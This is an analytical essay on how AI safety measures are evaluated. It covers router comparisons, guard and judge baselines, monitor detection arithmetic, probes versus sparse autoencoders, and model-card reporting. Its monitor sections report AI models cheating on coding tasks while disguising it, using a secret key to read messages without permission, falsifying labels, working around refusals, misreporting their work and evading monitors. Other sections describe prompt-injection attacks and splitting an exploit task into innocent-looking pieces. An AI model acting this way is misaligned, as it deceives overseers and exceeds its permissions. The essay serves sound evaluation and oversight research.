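A router with a true harm rate of 8% would be safer than all 44 models, yet it would look twice as harmful as the best-scoring model. Testing that model on fresh requests would reveal the mistake, because its measured harm rate would rise to about 10%.

Luck is only one of two parts of the bias. Bhatti and Vaddina call the difference in harm between the training choice and the hindsight choice the selection cost, and show that on average

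selection cost = optimism + regret

Optimism is the part due to chance, the gap between the safest model's true harm rate and the lowest rate observed in the test. With k models and n independent test requests, it is at most √(ln k / 2n). This limit grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks with more requests. Regret is the extra harm from choosing a model that isn't the safest for the test requests. In the invented example, regret is zero because the models are equally safe. Regret can be large when the test requests differ from the training requests, because the safest model for one category may do poorly on another.

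This second part seems to matter more in the HELM data. When the researchers split the requests at random, so that every category could appear in both training and test data, the loss from selection was only 0.3 points with two models and about 3 points with 44. When the test categories were new, it was about 4.5 and 11.3 points. The router also did much better with the random split, beating even the hindsight choice by 1.5 to 3.6 points, because it had seen every category before and could learn which models handled each one well.

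The relevant test depends on which attacks the router will face. If future attacks resemble past ones, the random division is a fair test, and choosing the comparator in hindsight does little harm. But safety measures usually face new kinds of attack too, and for those the choice of comparator can determine the test's result.

### What the router actually did

Choosing the rival fairly makes the router look better, but it doesn't show that routing works. The researchers had the router learn how much weight to give its predictions about individual requests. With 44 models and new categories, it learned to give them no weight and sent every request in a test group to the same model. In three of the five groups, that was the model an evaluator would have chosen on the training data. The 3.1-point advantage comes from the other two groups, and it reflects the difference between two ways of choosing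 a single model. With two, three or five models, the median difference between the router and the model chosen on the training data was zero.

Bhatti and Vaddina also built a router with no skill by shuffling each model's predicted harm among the requests. The shuffled router still favours models with low average predicted harm, but its choices don't depend on the content of each request. It did 1.1 points more harm than the best of the 44 models chosen in hindsight, while the real router, when made to follow its predictions fully, did 5.1 points more. A router can therefore do more harm than the safest model because it sometimes chooses other models, and in this set-up its predictions about individual requests did not reduce the difference.

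The researchers retracted an earlier, stronger conclusion. They had compared the router with the hindsight choice on only the requests that the two sent to different models. The router did more harm on these requests, so they claimed that its predictions were in the wrong direction exactly where it acted on them. But that result depended on the choice of rival. In the corrected analysis, on requests where the router and its rival chose different models, the router was 10.2 points worse than the hindsight choice and 7.7 points better than the training choice. The second figure covers only 146 of the 393 requests and again compares one fixed model with another, so it does not prove that the router routes well.

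A rival chosen only for low harm can also refuse too many harmless requests. The least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, and ranked 37th of 44 on over-refusal. A developer who replaced the router with this model would reduce harm partly by refusing more requests of every kind. If the pool had included a model that always refuses, choosing by harm alone would have selected it.

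### How far the result carries

The 44-model figures are the most striking in the study but also the least secure, because they depend heavily on the judge. With the GPT judge alone, the selection cost falls from 11.3 points to 1.2, and the router ties with the training choice. With two models, the selection cost is about 3 points under the GPT judge and 4.3 under the Llama judge, so the smaller pools are better evidence. The results also depend heavily on copyright requests, which make up about a quarter of the test. Without them, the difference between the two ways of dividing the requests falls from 4.1 points to 1.1 for pairs of models.

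Other datasets mostly show a smaller effect. The researchers checked seven safety datasets with pairs of models. In three, the selection penalty was clearly higher with new categories than with a random split, though in one of those it was only half a point. Three of the other four contain models with no harmful answers, so hindsight had little room to help. The benchmark that prompted the criticism did choose the best single model in hindsight, but on its released results this carried no penalty when all 20 models were available.

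A perfect router, which always picks the least harmful model for each request, is another policy that nobody can deploy, but it gives an upper limit on how much any router could reduce harm. On AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that a perfect router would reduce harm by at most two points, because the best single model already resisted nearly all the attacks. A developer who made this calculation before training an agent router could learn that one isn't worth building for such a test.

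The researchers recommend choosing the comparator using training data and then freezing it, stating which categories the test holds out, and separately reporting the comparator chosen in hindsight. They also ask evaluators to publish the results for each request so that readers could choose a different rival and rerun the comparison.

Choosing a mitigation after seeing the test results can make it look better than it is, just as it does for a rival policy. Chen and colleagues compared three versions of Anthropic's data filter at several cut-off scores, and reported the 33% reduction for one version at one cut-off. They chose that version using the same kinds of test that they used to report the result. Some of the 33% may therefore be luck, and testing the filter on new questions would show how much.

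### Rivals that are weak or badly measured

A strong rival chosen in hindsight makes a mitigation look worse than it is. Developers more often have reason to make the opposite mistake of comparing their mitigation with a rival they have set up badly.

The judge prompts in the CourtGuard study show how much this can matter. In CourtGuard, one agent argues that a response breaks a written policy, another defends the response, and a third decides. Suleymanov and colleagues ran CourtGuard and its rivals on the same eight test sets, and ran several of the rivals on the same two underlying models.

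| Method | Average accuracy with Llama-3-70B | Average accuracy with GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge prompt | 63% | 83% |
| Prompt that asks for reasoning | 86% | 85% |
| Several agents voting | 86% | 86% |
| CourtGuard, two rounds of debate | 86% | 87% |

With Llama, CourtGuard beats the ordinary prompt by 23 points but does not beat the reasoning prompt. Both comparisons are sound measurements because they use the same model and test items, but the ordinary prompt is a poor way to use Llama. A paper that compared CourtGuard only with the ordinary prompt could credit the debate with an improvement that a better prompt achieves alone. With GPT-OSS, CourtGuard leads the ordinary prompt by only 4 points, because that model does well with either prompt.

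The debate also uses more compute, since two rounds take four contributions from the agents plus a verdict, while a prompted judge gives one answer. CourtGuard may still be worth using for a company whose rules change often, because its agents argue from policy documents that the company can replace. It reached 90% accuracy on a test of Wikipedia vandalism after a change of policy. Adapting to a new policy is a different claim from being more accurate on standard safety tests, and testing it requires rivals that also receive the new policy. For agents, a few lines of safety instructions play the same role as the reasoning prompt does here.

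Even a well-chosen rival is uninformative if its score comes from different tests. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, August 2026 preprint) describes a guard that uses a small fixed model to convert each text into a vector, then compares it with stored reference points for safe and unsafe text. The paper reports results as an AUC, the chance that a guard gives a randomly chosen unsafe item a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

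The preprint's main comparison lists average AUCs of 0.951 for Llama-Guard-3, 0.948 for WildGuard and 0.876 for HoloAegis. The same column lists 0.948 for a simple rival that looks up the most similar labelled examples, but that figure comes from one test, ToxicChat, while the HoloAegis figure is an average over seven. With 300 reference points, as in this comparison, HoloAegis scored 0.959 for detecting toxicity on ToxicChat. The two methods are therefore about level on that test, though the column makes the simple rival look far ahead.

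The choice of tests can easily produce a gap of this size. HoloAegis averages 0.97 on its two ToxicChat tests and HarmBench, but 0.74 on BeaverTails, XSTest and HaluBench, so a vendor could make the same guard look excellent or mediocre by choosing which tests to average. With 300 reference points on every test, the seven-test average is 0.876, but picking the best number of reference points for each test after seeing the scores would raise it to 0.904.

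A fair comparison scores every guard on the same test set, with the settings fixed beforehand. Using the same items ensures that no guard scores better because it faced easier tests, and it lets an evaluator compare the guards' errors item by item.

Results from the same benchmark may not be comparable, because the runs can face different attacks. Bhatti and Vaddina found that simply pooling published AgentDojo results made one defence appear to raise the harm rate, to 41.7%. The defended runs all faced a single family of attacks, while the undefended runs covered fifteen families, many of them weaker. When the researchers compared runs that faced the same family, every defence reduced harm.

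## Monitors and what they add

A developer who says that a monitor works may mean that it detects misconduct or that it reduces harm. Reducing harm also requires a person or a program to respond in time.

If the monitor flags a share d of the harmful cases, and someone stops a share s of the flagged ones before the damage happens, then

effect on harm = H(without) × d × s

A monitor that detects 60% of harmful cases reduces harm by 30% if reviewers stop half of the detected cases in time. If reviewers read the flags the next morning, after an agent has deleted files, the reduction is zero, although the flags may still help the developer repair the damage.

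The value of s can vary even for one monitor. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour in GPT-6 Astra runs alongside the agent's work rather than approving each action, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. In many cases the monitor can pause or end a conversation automatically. But for some requests from outside software, which carry no lasting conversation identifier, it can send an alert but can't pause anything. Even with the same detection rate, it would prevent less harm for those requests.

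The comparator for a claim about harm is the same agent on the same tasks with no monitor. In simulated tasks, a developer can create this comparator by letting the monitor record its flags without acting on them. These runs give both the harm rate without intervention and the monitor's detection rate.

### Random flags at the same rate

A claim about detection needs another comparator, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch all misconduct. If a policy flags a share f of cases at random, it catches a share f of the bad ones on average. A monitor's gain over random flagging is therefore

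gain = detection rate / f

In a hypothetical example, an agent performs 100,000 tasks, 100 of which are bad. Reviewers have time to check 1,000 tasks, so f, the fraction reviewed, is 1%. Flagging tasks at random would catch one bad task on average, and would catch none about 37% of the time.

| Policy | Flags | Bad tasks caught | Precision | Gain over random flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
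| Random flags | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Monitor that sees only actions | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 40 |
| Cheaper detector | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 50 |
| Monitor under test | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 60 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Dividing it by the share of all tasks that are bad gives the same gain (6%/0.1% = 60). The monitor's flags are 60 times as likely to be correct as random flags, but 94% of them are still false alarms.

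The gain can't exceed 1/f, where f is the flag rate, so it is useful only for comparing monitors with the same flag rate. A monitor that flagged 20% of tasks and caught 95 of the 100 bad ones would have a gain of just 4.75, although it would miss far fewer bad tasks.

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 60-fold gain, but a customer who already has the cheaper detector would catch only 10 more bad tasks per 100,000 by replacing it. Similarly, the value of letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning is the 20 more cases it catches than the monitor that sees only actions.

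Precision also depends on how common misconduct is, and many test sets contain far more of it than real use does. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained detectors for spam and dishonest answers with as few as one to ten bad examples, then scored them on sets in which half the items were bad. That is sensible for comparing training methods, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a reviewer would face. The invented monitor under test catches 60% of bad tasks and wrongly flags 0.94% of good ones. Its precision would be 98% on a half-bad test set, compared with 6% in use.

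### Reading reasoning and reading actions

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of how much this text helps a monitor, which in their tests is a model that answers a question about what another model did during a task. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes how they compared monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or all the messages.

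The study used three kinds of test. In the first, the researchers changed the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judged whether the change had influenced the answer. In the second, the model worked on problems with few valid solutions, and the monitor had to identify the steps the model took. In the third, the monitor predicted a property of the output that the researchers could check independently, such as whether the model had cheated on an impossible coding task.

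Monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions, and longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor. Length can therefore distort a comparison between models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used the same tests on two Google models and found them about equally easy to monitor, even though one wrote less reasoning in every test.

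The advantage of reading the reasoning also depends on the type of misconduct. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be incriminating enough by themselves. Deliberately poor work is harder to identify from actions, because it can look like an honest mistake. The design of some tests also favours reading the reasoning, since an answer based on a hint may look the same as one reached without it.

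OpenAI summarises these results with a score called g-mean². *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) defines the g-mean as the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of bad cases caught) and specificity (the share of good cases left alone), so its square is

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Flagging everything and flagging nothing both score zero. Flagging a random fraction f of cases scores f(1 − f) on average, which is never more than 0.25, so a monitor that scores well above 0.25 is doing better than chance.

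However, the score doesn't account for how rare misconduct is. A monitor that flags 90% of bad tasks and 10% of good ones scores 0.81, while the invented monitor under test scores 0.59. The higher-scoring monitor would flag 10,080 of the 100,000 tasks, and 90 of those flags would be correct, a precision of 0.9%. Reviewers who could check only 1,000 of its flags at random would find about 9 bad tasks, instead of the 60 they would find with the monitor under test.

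### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A comparison with a simpler detector helped change the direction of a research programme at Google DeepMind. The programme studied sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally matching one concept. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of whether these features help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The comparator was a linear probe, which uses the same internal activity but learns from labelled examples.

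The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some with jailbreaks that the detectors had not seen. To make the test harder, they put harmful text inside some harmless requests, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, so it almost always gave a harmful prompt a higher score than a harmless one. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did nearly as well as the probe on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected it to do better than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

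A further test suggested that the autoencoder had discarded useful information. The researchers rebuilt the model's internal activity from the autoencoder's features and trained a linear probe on the result. On unfamiliar prompts, this probe scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activity. Training the autoencoder further on chat data narrowed the gap only to 0.039.

The linear probe, a simpler method, did better than the 20-feature detector. The detector would have looked excellent if it had been compared only with random flagging. Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing the probe's better performance along with negative results from other groups.

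The autoencoder did help the researchers clean their data. Through one feature, they found that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this difference because a probe could have relied on it. Marks, another interpretability researcher, also objected to treating the result as a test of autoencoders in general, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat an ordinary probe at this task. That is a reasonable defence of autoencoders for other purposes, but it gives a developer no reason to choose one for this kind of monitoring.

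Later work mostly supports the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that adding autoencoders to simpler methods gave no consistent improvement across datasets. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they report that promising gains disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested both methods on artificial data with known features. Linear probes averaged an F1 score of 0.974, and the best autoencoder averaged about 0.88.

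Autoencoders may be more useful when a developer has no labelled examples of harm, because an ordinary probe needs labels. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports that autoencoder features raised the average AUC of one unsupervised detection method from 0.692 to 0.806. But Tyagi and Heimersheim's results suggest that a probe can be worth trying with even a handful of labelled examples.

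Probes should also be compared with a simpler method. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared them with a classifier that uses only the prompt's text. On a test where both harmful and harmless prompts contain alarming words, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the classifier's. On a second set of prompts, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher, depending on the model.

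The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in the second set. If 1% of 100,000 requests were like these, they alone would produce 290 to 420 false alarms.

### Astra's flags

Developers also use monitors to measure how well a model behaves, as in OpenAI's comparison of Sol and Astra on 54,218 simulated coding tasks (73 serious flags against 34). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites this result in support of its claim that Astra is better aligned, and reports separately that Astra has become harder to monitor. The second finding affects how to read the first, because

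flags = misconduct × detection rate + false alarms

Fewer flags could therefore mean less misconduct, weaker detection or fewer false alarms.

Weaker detection is a particular concern if the monitor relies on the model's reasoning. OpenAI says in the Astra card that it identified misalignment in these tasks by judging the chain of thought. It also says its production monitor reads actions and their results, so the flagging system may have used those too. OpenAI compared the two models under each kind of monitor in separate tests based on the 2025 study.

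| What the monitor reads | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Reasoning and actions | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row exists because Astra writes shorter reasoning that often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a cheating workaround as normal code organisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing the restriction. OpenAI doesn't consider this wording proof of deliberate concealment. Sol was also the monitor in these tests, and it may interpret its own style of reasoning more easily.

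Astra can also do more than Sol without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve about half of the mathematics problems that take people 31 minutes this way. The equivalent figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at evading monitors when instructed to do so.

It is an inference, not a finding in the card, that weaker detection explains part of the fall in flags. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, raises the same concern. OpenAI asks readers to consider its alignment results alongside the limitations of monitoring, but gives no detection rate for either model on these tasks. If we ignore false alarms, the change in misconduct depends on how the two detection rates compare:

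| Astra's detection rate as a share of Sol's | Implied change in serious misconduct |
|---|---|
| 100% | 53% fall |
| 80% | 42% fall |
| 60% | 22% fall |
| 47% | No change |
| 40% | 16% rise |

False alarms could shift the result in either direction. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 tasks from each model, about 27 of each model's flags would be false, leaving 46 correct flags for Sol and 7 for Astra, a fall of 85%. But Sol may have had more false alarms than Astra. In the impossible coding tasks, Sol's innocent reasoning sometimes looked suspicious because it mentioned shortcuts that Sol had tried and then reversed. In that case, flags would have fallen partly because Astra's innocent reasoning looked less suspicious, rather than because Astra behaved better.

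Mowshowitz points out that flags for deception fell about fivefold, while flags overall fell by about half. He interprets the extra drop as deception that the monitor missed. That is possible, but there is also evidence that Astra is more honest than Sol. In one test, Sol gave misleading reports about coding work four times as often as Astra. In another, where the models' search tool did not work, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often. Both tests are based on the model's final message to the user, so short reasoning is less likely to hide a failure.

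Several other tests in the card also measure what the models did:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal of a command | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels in Apollo Research's test | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

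OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so it can't have trained the model on them. Those tests and the workplace results make it likely that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. Part of the improvement could still come from Astra recognising tests more often, which is why Apollo considered its own low rates weak evidence. The flag counts are consistent with a real improvement, but they don't establish that serious misconduct fell by half.

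### Seeding known misconduct

OpenAI could distinguish better behaviour from weaker detection by adding known cases of misconduct to both models' runs and counting how many the monitor flags. Suppose the monitor catches 160 of 200 added cases for Sol (80%) and 100 of 200 for Astra (50%). Dividing the original flags by these rates gives about 91 serious cases for Sol (73/0.8) and 68 for Astra (34/0.5), so misconduct would have fallen by 25% rather than 53%. If the monitor caught 80% of the added cases for both models, the estimated fall would remain 53%, though false alarms could still distort it.

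Each model has to produce its own seeded cases, because copying the same transcripts into both arms would remove the differences in how the models write, and those differences are the reason to suspect unequal detection. In some of its other tests, OpenAI instructs a model to carry out a hidden second task, then deletes the instruction from the record before the monitor reads it. The same method would work here, although a model following an instruction may explain its actions differently from one that oversteps on its own.

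Unprompted misconduct would be more realistic. A program could check the computer afterwards for evidence such as a deleted file or a stolen password, without relying on the monitor. But collecting enough cases would be expensive. The monitor flagged Sol about once per 743 tasks, so if every flag was correct and the monitor missed nothing, collecting 200 unprompted cases would take roughly 150,000 tasks.

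The seeded cases should also be as subtle as the real ones. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the honeypot and did not mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. The serious flags in the coding simulation involved less obvious behaviour. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. A monitor could catch every honeypot attack and still miss many cases like this.

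To deal with false alarms, reviewers could check all 107 original flags by hand without knowing which model produced them. OpenAI could also run the existing records through a monitor that reads only actions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's. If this monitor also raised far fewer correct flags for Astra, weaker detection would therefore be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

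## What model cards and rules ask developers to report

Only OpenAI can check whether Astra's behaviour improved or detection weakened, because outsiders have neither its records nor its monitor. For most claims about safety measures, readers depend on what the developer chooses to publish and what the few rules require it to include.

### Six developers in 2025

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues searched six developers' safety documents for tests of dangerous capabilities before mitigation and tests of the model afterward.

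| Developer and models | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, as thresholds crossed or not crossed | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen | No | A few basic results |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | No | No |

Only OpenAI's card for o1 let readers compare the two, and OpenAI did not do this consistently. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a short account of the survey, that OpenAI rated Deep Research, a tool built on its o3 model, as medium risk without yet publishing the evaluations, which it promised to release later.

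Meta publicly reported its result on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in one sentence, which said it had found no "meaningful uplift" for malicious actors from Llama 3.1. Uplift is the improvement over what the same people could do without the model, so the claim depends on a comparator. Meta gave no figures for performance with or without the model, and did not make clear whether the model it tested had its mitigations in place.

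The survey criticised undefined phrases, including Anthropic's "low-refusal" and "without guardrails" from Meta's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic did not explain how often a "low-refusal" model still refused.

Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, which tests what AI agents can do by themselves, mostly tested the released versions of models rather than the unmitigated ones. They suggest this may be because the evaluators had limited access to the unmitigated versions.

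### Six questions for a recent card

Developers now publish much more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, is more than 200 pages long. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for the public, and Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions for approved users in fields such as biology.

A reader can check six things about each safety result: whether the developer names the comparator, runs both systems on the same test, and gives absolute levels and margins of error; whether the system's safeguards were on or off; and how often it refused harmless requests. The answers differ between the tests in this card.

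| Test | Comparators named | Same test | Levels | Margins of error | Safeguards | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Filters off, system prompt off and on | Yes |
| Malicious requests to a coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Filters off, usual coding prompt on | Yes, as success on permitted tasks |
| Malicious computer use | Yes | Yes, but reasoning settings differ | Yes | No | Off | No |
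| Prompt injection, coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Blocking classifiers on, injection probes off and on | No |
| Prompt injection, browser agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Blocking classifiers on, other safeguards off and on | No |

The missing margins of error matter most in the computer-use test, which has 112 tasks. Fable 5.1 refused 85.71% and the earlier Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75%. If each task counts once, those are 96 and 105 refusals, and the margin of error on the 8-point difference is about 8 points. The result may show a real regression, but readers have to do this calculation themselves to see how uncertain it is. The test also has no harmless tasks, so Opus 5 may have refused more requests of every kind.

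For prompt injection, Anthropic reports how often attacks succeed but not how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with each safeguard.

### How one setting reverses the result

The chat tests are the most complete. Anthropic ran each model through its API, which developers build on, first with no system prompt and then with the safety instructions used on claude.ai. The first two columns below show 100% minus the card's harmless response rate.

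| | Harmful answers, no prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai prompt | Harmless requests refused, no prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |

Fable 5.1 gave 46% more harmful answers than Opus 5 without the prompt, but about a third as many with it. Anthropic could have described the new model as less safe than Opus 5 by reporting only the results without the prompt, or as safer by reporting only the results with it. The first column, which shows results without the prompt, is the relevant one for a company that builds on the API and writes no safety instructions of its own.

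The table also shows how well the system prompt works as a mitigation. For Fable 5.1, it prevented 4.86 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and added 0.34 refusals per 100 harmless ones. The first figure may overstate the harm prevented, because Anthropic graded strictly. Many of the answers it counted as harmful discouraged drug use but included procedural details.

Anthropic updated these tests before rerunning the older models, so, as with OpenAI's cards, readers shouldn't compare the scores with those in earlier ones.

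### A score that belongs to another model

The prompt injection results show why "safeguards off" needs a precise definition. Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded with and without its injection probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. These results are for the stronger of two attackers, with reasoning switched on.

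| | Attack success without probes | Attack success with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Anthropic's blocking classifiers were still on for the first column, so it doesn't measure four unprotected models. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as related to hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened with about 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, with none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

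If requests and attempts match up roughly one to one, attacks succeeded on about 89% of the requests that went to Opus 4.8 (56.87/64). The score for Fable 5.1 therefore mostly measures how often the classifier hands over a request and how often attacks on Opus 4.8 succeed. It is still the right figure for a customer, who gets the whole system. But it doesn't show how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks on its own. The 2,826 requests with no successes don't show that either, because the classifier decided which requests reached Fable 5.1, and the attacks it flagged may have been the more dangerous ones.

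Anthropic discloses all of this next to the results and attributes almost all of the 30-point improvement over Fable 5 to the fallback. Without the breakdown, a reader would probably credit the new model.

The table of browser test results leaves out the attack success rate with only the injection probes running. Customers need that comparator to decide whether to turn on "auto mode" in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that checks the agent's actions. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts with the extra safeguards off and in none with auto mode on. But Cowork always runs the probes, so the configuration with the extra safeguards off doesn't exist in the product, as Anthropic acknowledges.

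Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its "most robust Fable-class model to date" against prompt injection. Fable 5 is the only other Fable model in these tests, so the phrase means that Fable 5.1 did at least as well as one predecessor. With the extra safeguards off, attacks succeeded less often against Sonnet 5, a model from another class, than against Fable 5.1 in both the coding and browser tests.

### Names that change their meaning

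Some of the vagueness that the 2025 survey criticised remains. Different parts of the card use the name Mythos 5.1 for a product with more permissive safeguards, a model with no safeguards, and, in the chat tests, results from the API without a system prompt. The card is also inconsistent about the helpful-only version, which the introduction defines as having no safeguards but the section on influence campaigns describes as having "reduced harmlessness training". A model with reduced training might still refuse, and Anthropic gives no refusal rate for it in that test.

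The helpful-only version scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on two simulated influence campaigns, while the fully trained model refused to take part. The 2025 survey called for reporting both kinds of result. Anthropic considers the helpful-only scores inconclusive as a measure of capability because they are near the maximum and Claude simulated the campaigns' targets.

For hacking, Anthropic reports scores without safeguards but gives an argument instead of scores with safeguards. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on a version of Firefox. Anthropic reports no such score for Fable 5.1. It reasons that its classifiers fired consistently on these tests, so Opus 4.8 would do the work and Fable 5.1 would add nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 offers.

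That follows for requests that are openly about hacking, but attackers can also split a task into innocent-looking pieces, as outside testers from Trajectory Labs did over about 74 hours. They never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they got one by combining Fable 5.1's answers with the work of a less capable model, which supplied the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, but doesn't present this as a result. Testing it would require the same people to attempt the same tasks with only the weaker model.

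### OpenAI's levels and summaries

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI also names its comparators, runs them on the same tests and gives each model's score for many results. Readers can use these scores to check OpenAI's summaries. In the safety overview, OpenAI describes Astra's responses to challenging requests as a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that Astra either handled unsafe requests better without refusing more harmless ones, or refused fewer harmless requests without handling unsafe ones worse. On a different test in the card's appendix, however, Astra refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, while Sol refused 1.1%.

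Mowshowitz's list of highlights from the GPT-6.2 card mostly gives the direction of each change, without the levels before and after. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new models more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors. Readers need the levels to judge whether any of these changes is large enough to matter.

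For a single measure, Moonshot went further by also publishing a hacking score for a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal.

### A change with no levels

A reported increase in refusals means little without the refusal rates. According to Bowen and colleagues, Google reported in its 2024 documentation for Gemini 1.5 that the model refused more often than previous models, but gave no refusal rates. Google also didn't report how the model performed without mitigations, which mattered because its cloud customers could at the time fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on unrestricted data and easily remove the refusals.

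Two invented situations fit Google's statement equally well. In both, refusals of dangerous requests rise by 8 points.

| | Situation A, old → new | Situation B, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 90% → 98% | 10% → 18% |
| Harmful answers | 10% → 2% | 90% → 82% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% → 1% | 2% → 10% |
| Gap between the two refusal rates | 89 → 97 points | 8 → 8 points |

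In situation A, the developer has removed four-fifths of the remaining harmful answers without making the model less useful. In situation B, the new model refuses more requests of every kind, is no better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, and still answers most of the dangerous ones. A reader could not tell from the 8-point rise which had happened.

A relative figure would distinguish these two cases, since harmful answers fall by 80% in A and 9% in B, but it would not show how often either model gives harmful answers. Google would have to report the refusal rates of both models on both kinds of request. It would also have to name the older model, because "previous models" could mean any of several.

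### Outside criticism of Anthropic's card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares the card for the preceding models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers examined the documents and did not test the models.

Simula's most serious criticism concerns regressions. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks. Simula also lists weaker protection against prompt injection and worse handling of self-harm. Anthropic disclosed these results, but Simula argues that it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the pattern common to the industry.

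Like Google's statement, Simula's own summary leaves out the rates. It reports a sevenfold increase, which could mean the model went from compromising 0.1% of tasks to 0.7%, or from 10% to 70%.

If Fable 5 was more vulnerable to prompt injection than its predecessors, some of the improvement over Fable 5 in the newer Fable 5.1 card only reverses that regression.

Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest capability results. Some depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. Simula credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that leaked into training data. However, it notes that Anthropic had stopped giving some details about the leaks.

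Another criticism is that Anthropic had added, without explicitly telling users, a safeguard that reduced performance on some advanced tasks. Such a hidden safeguard would make the model a misleading comparator on those tasks, much as sandbagging does.

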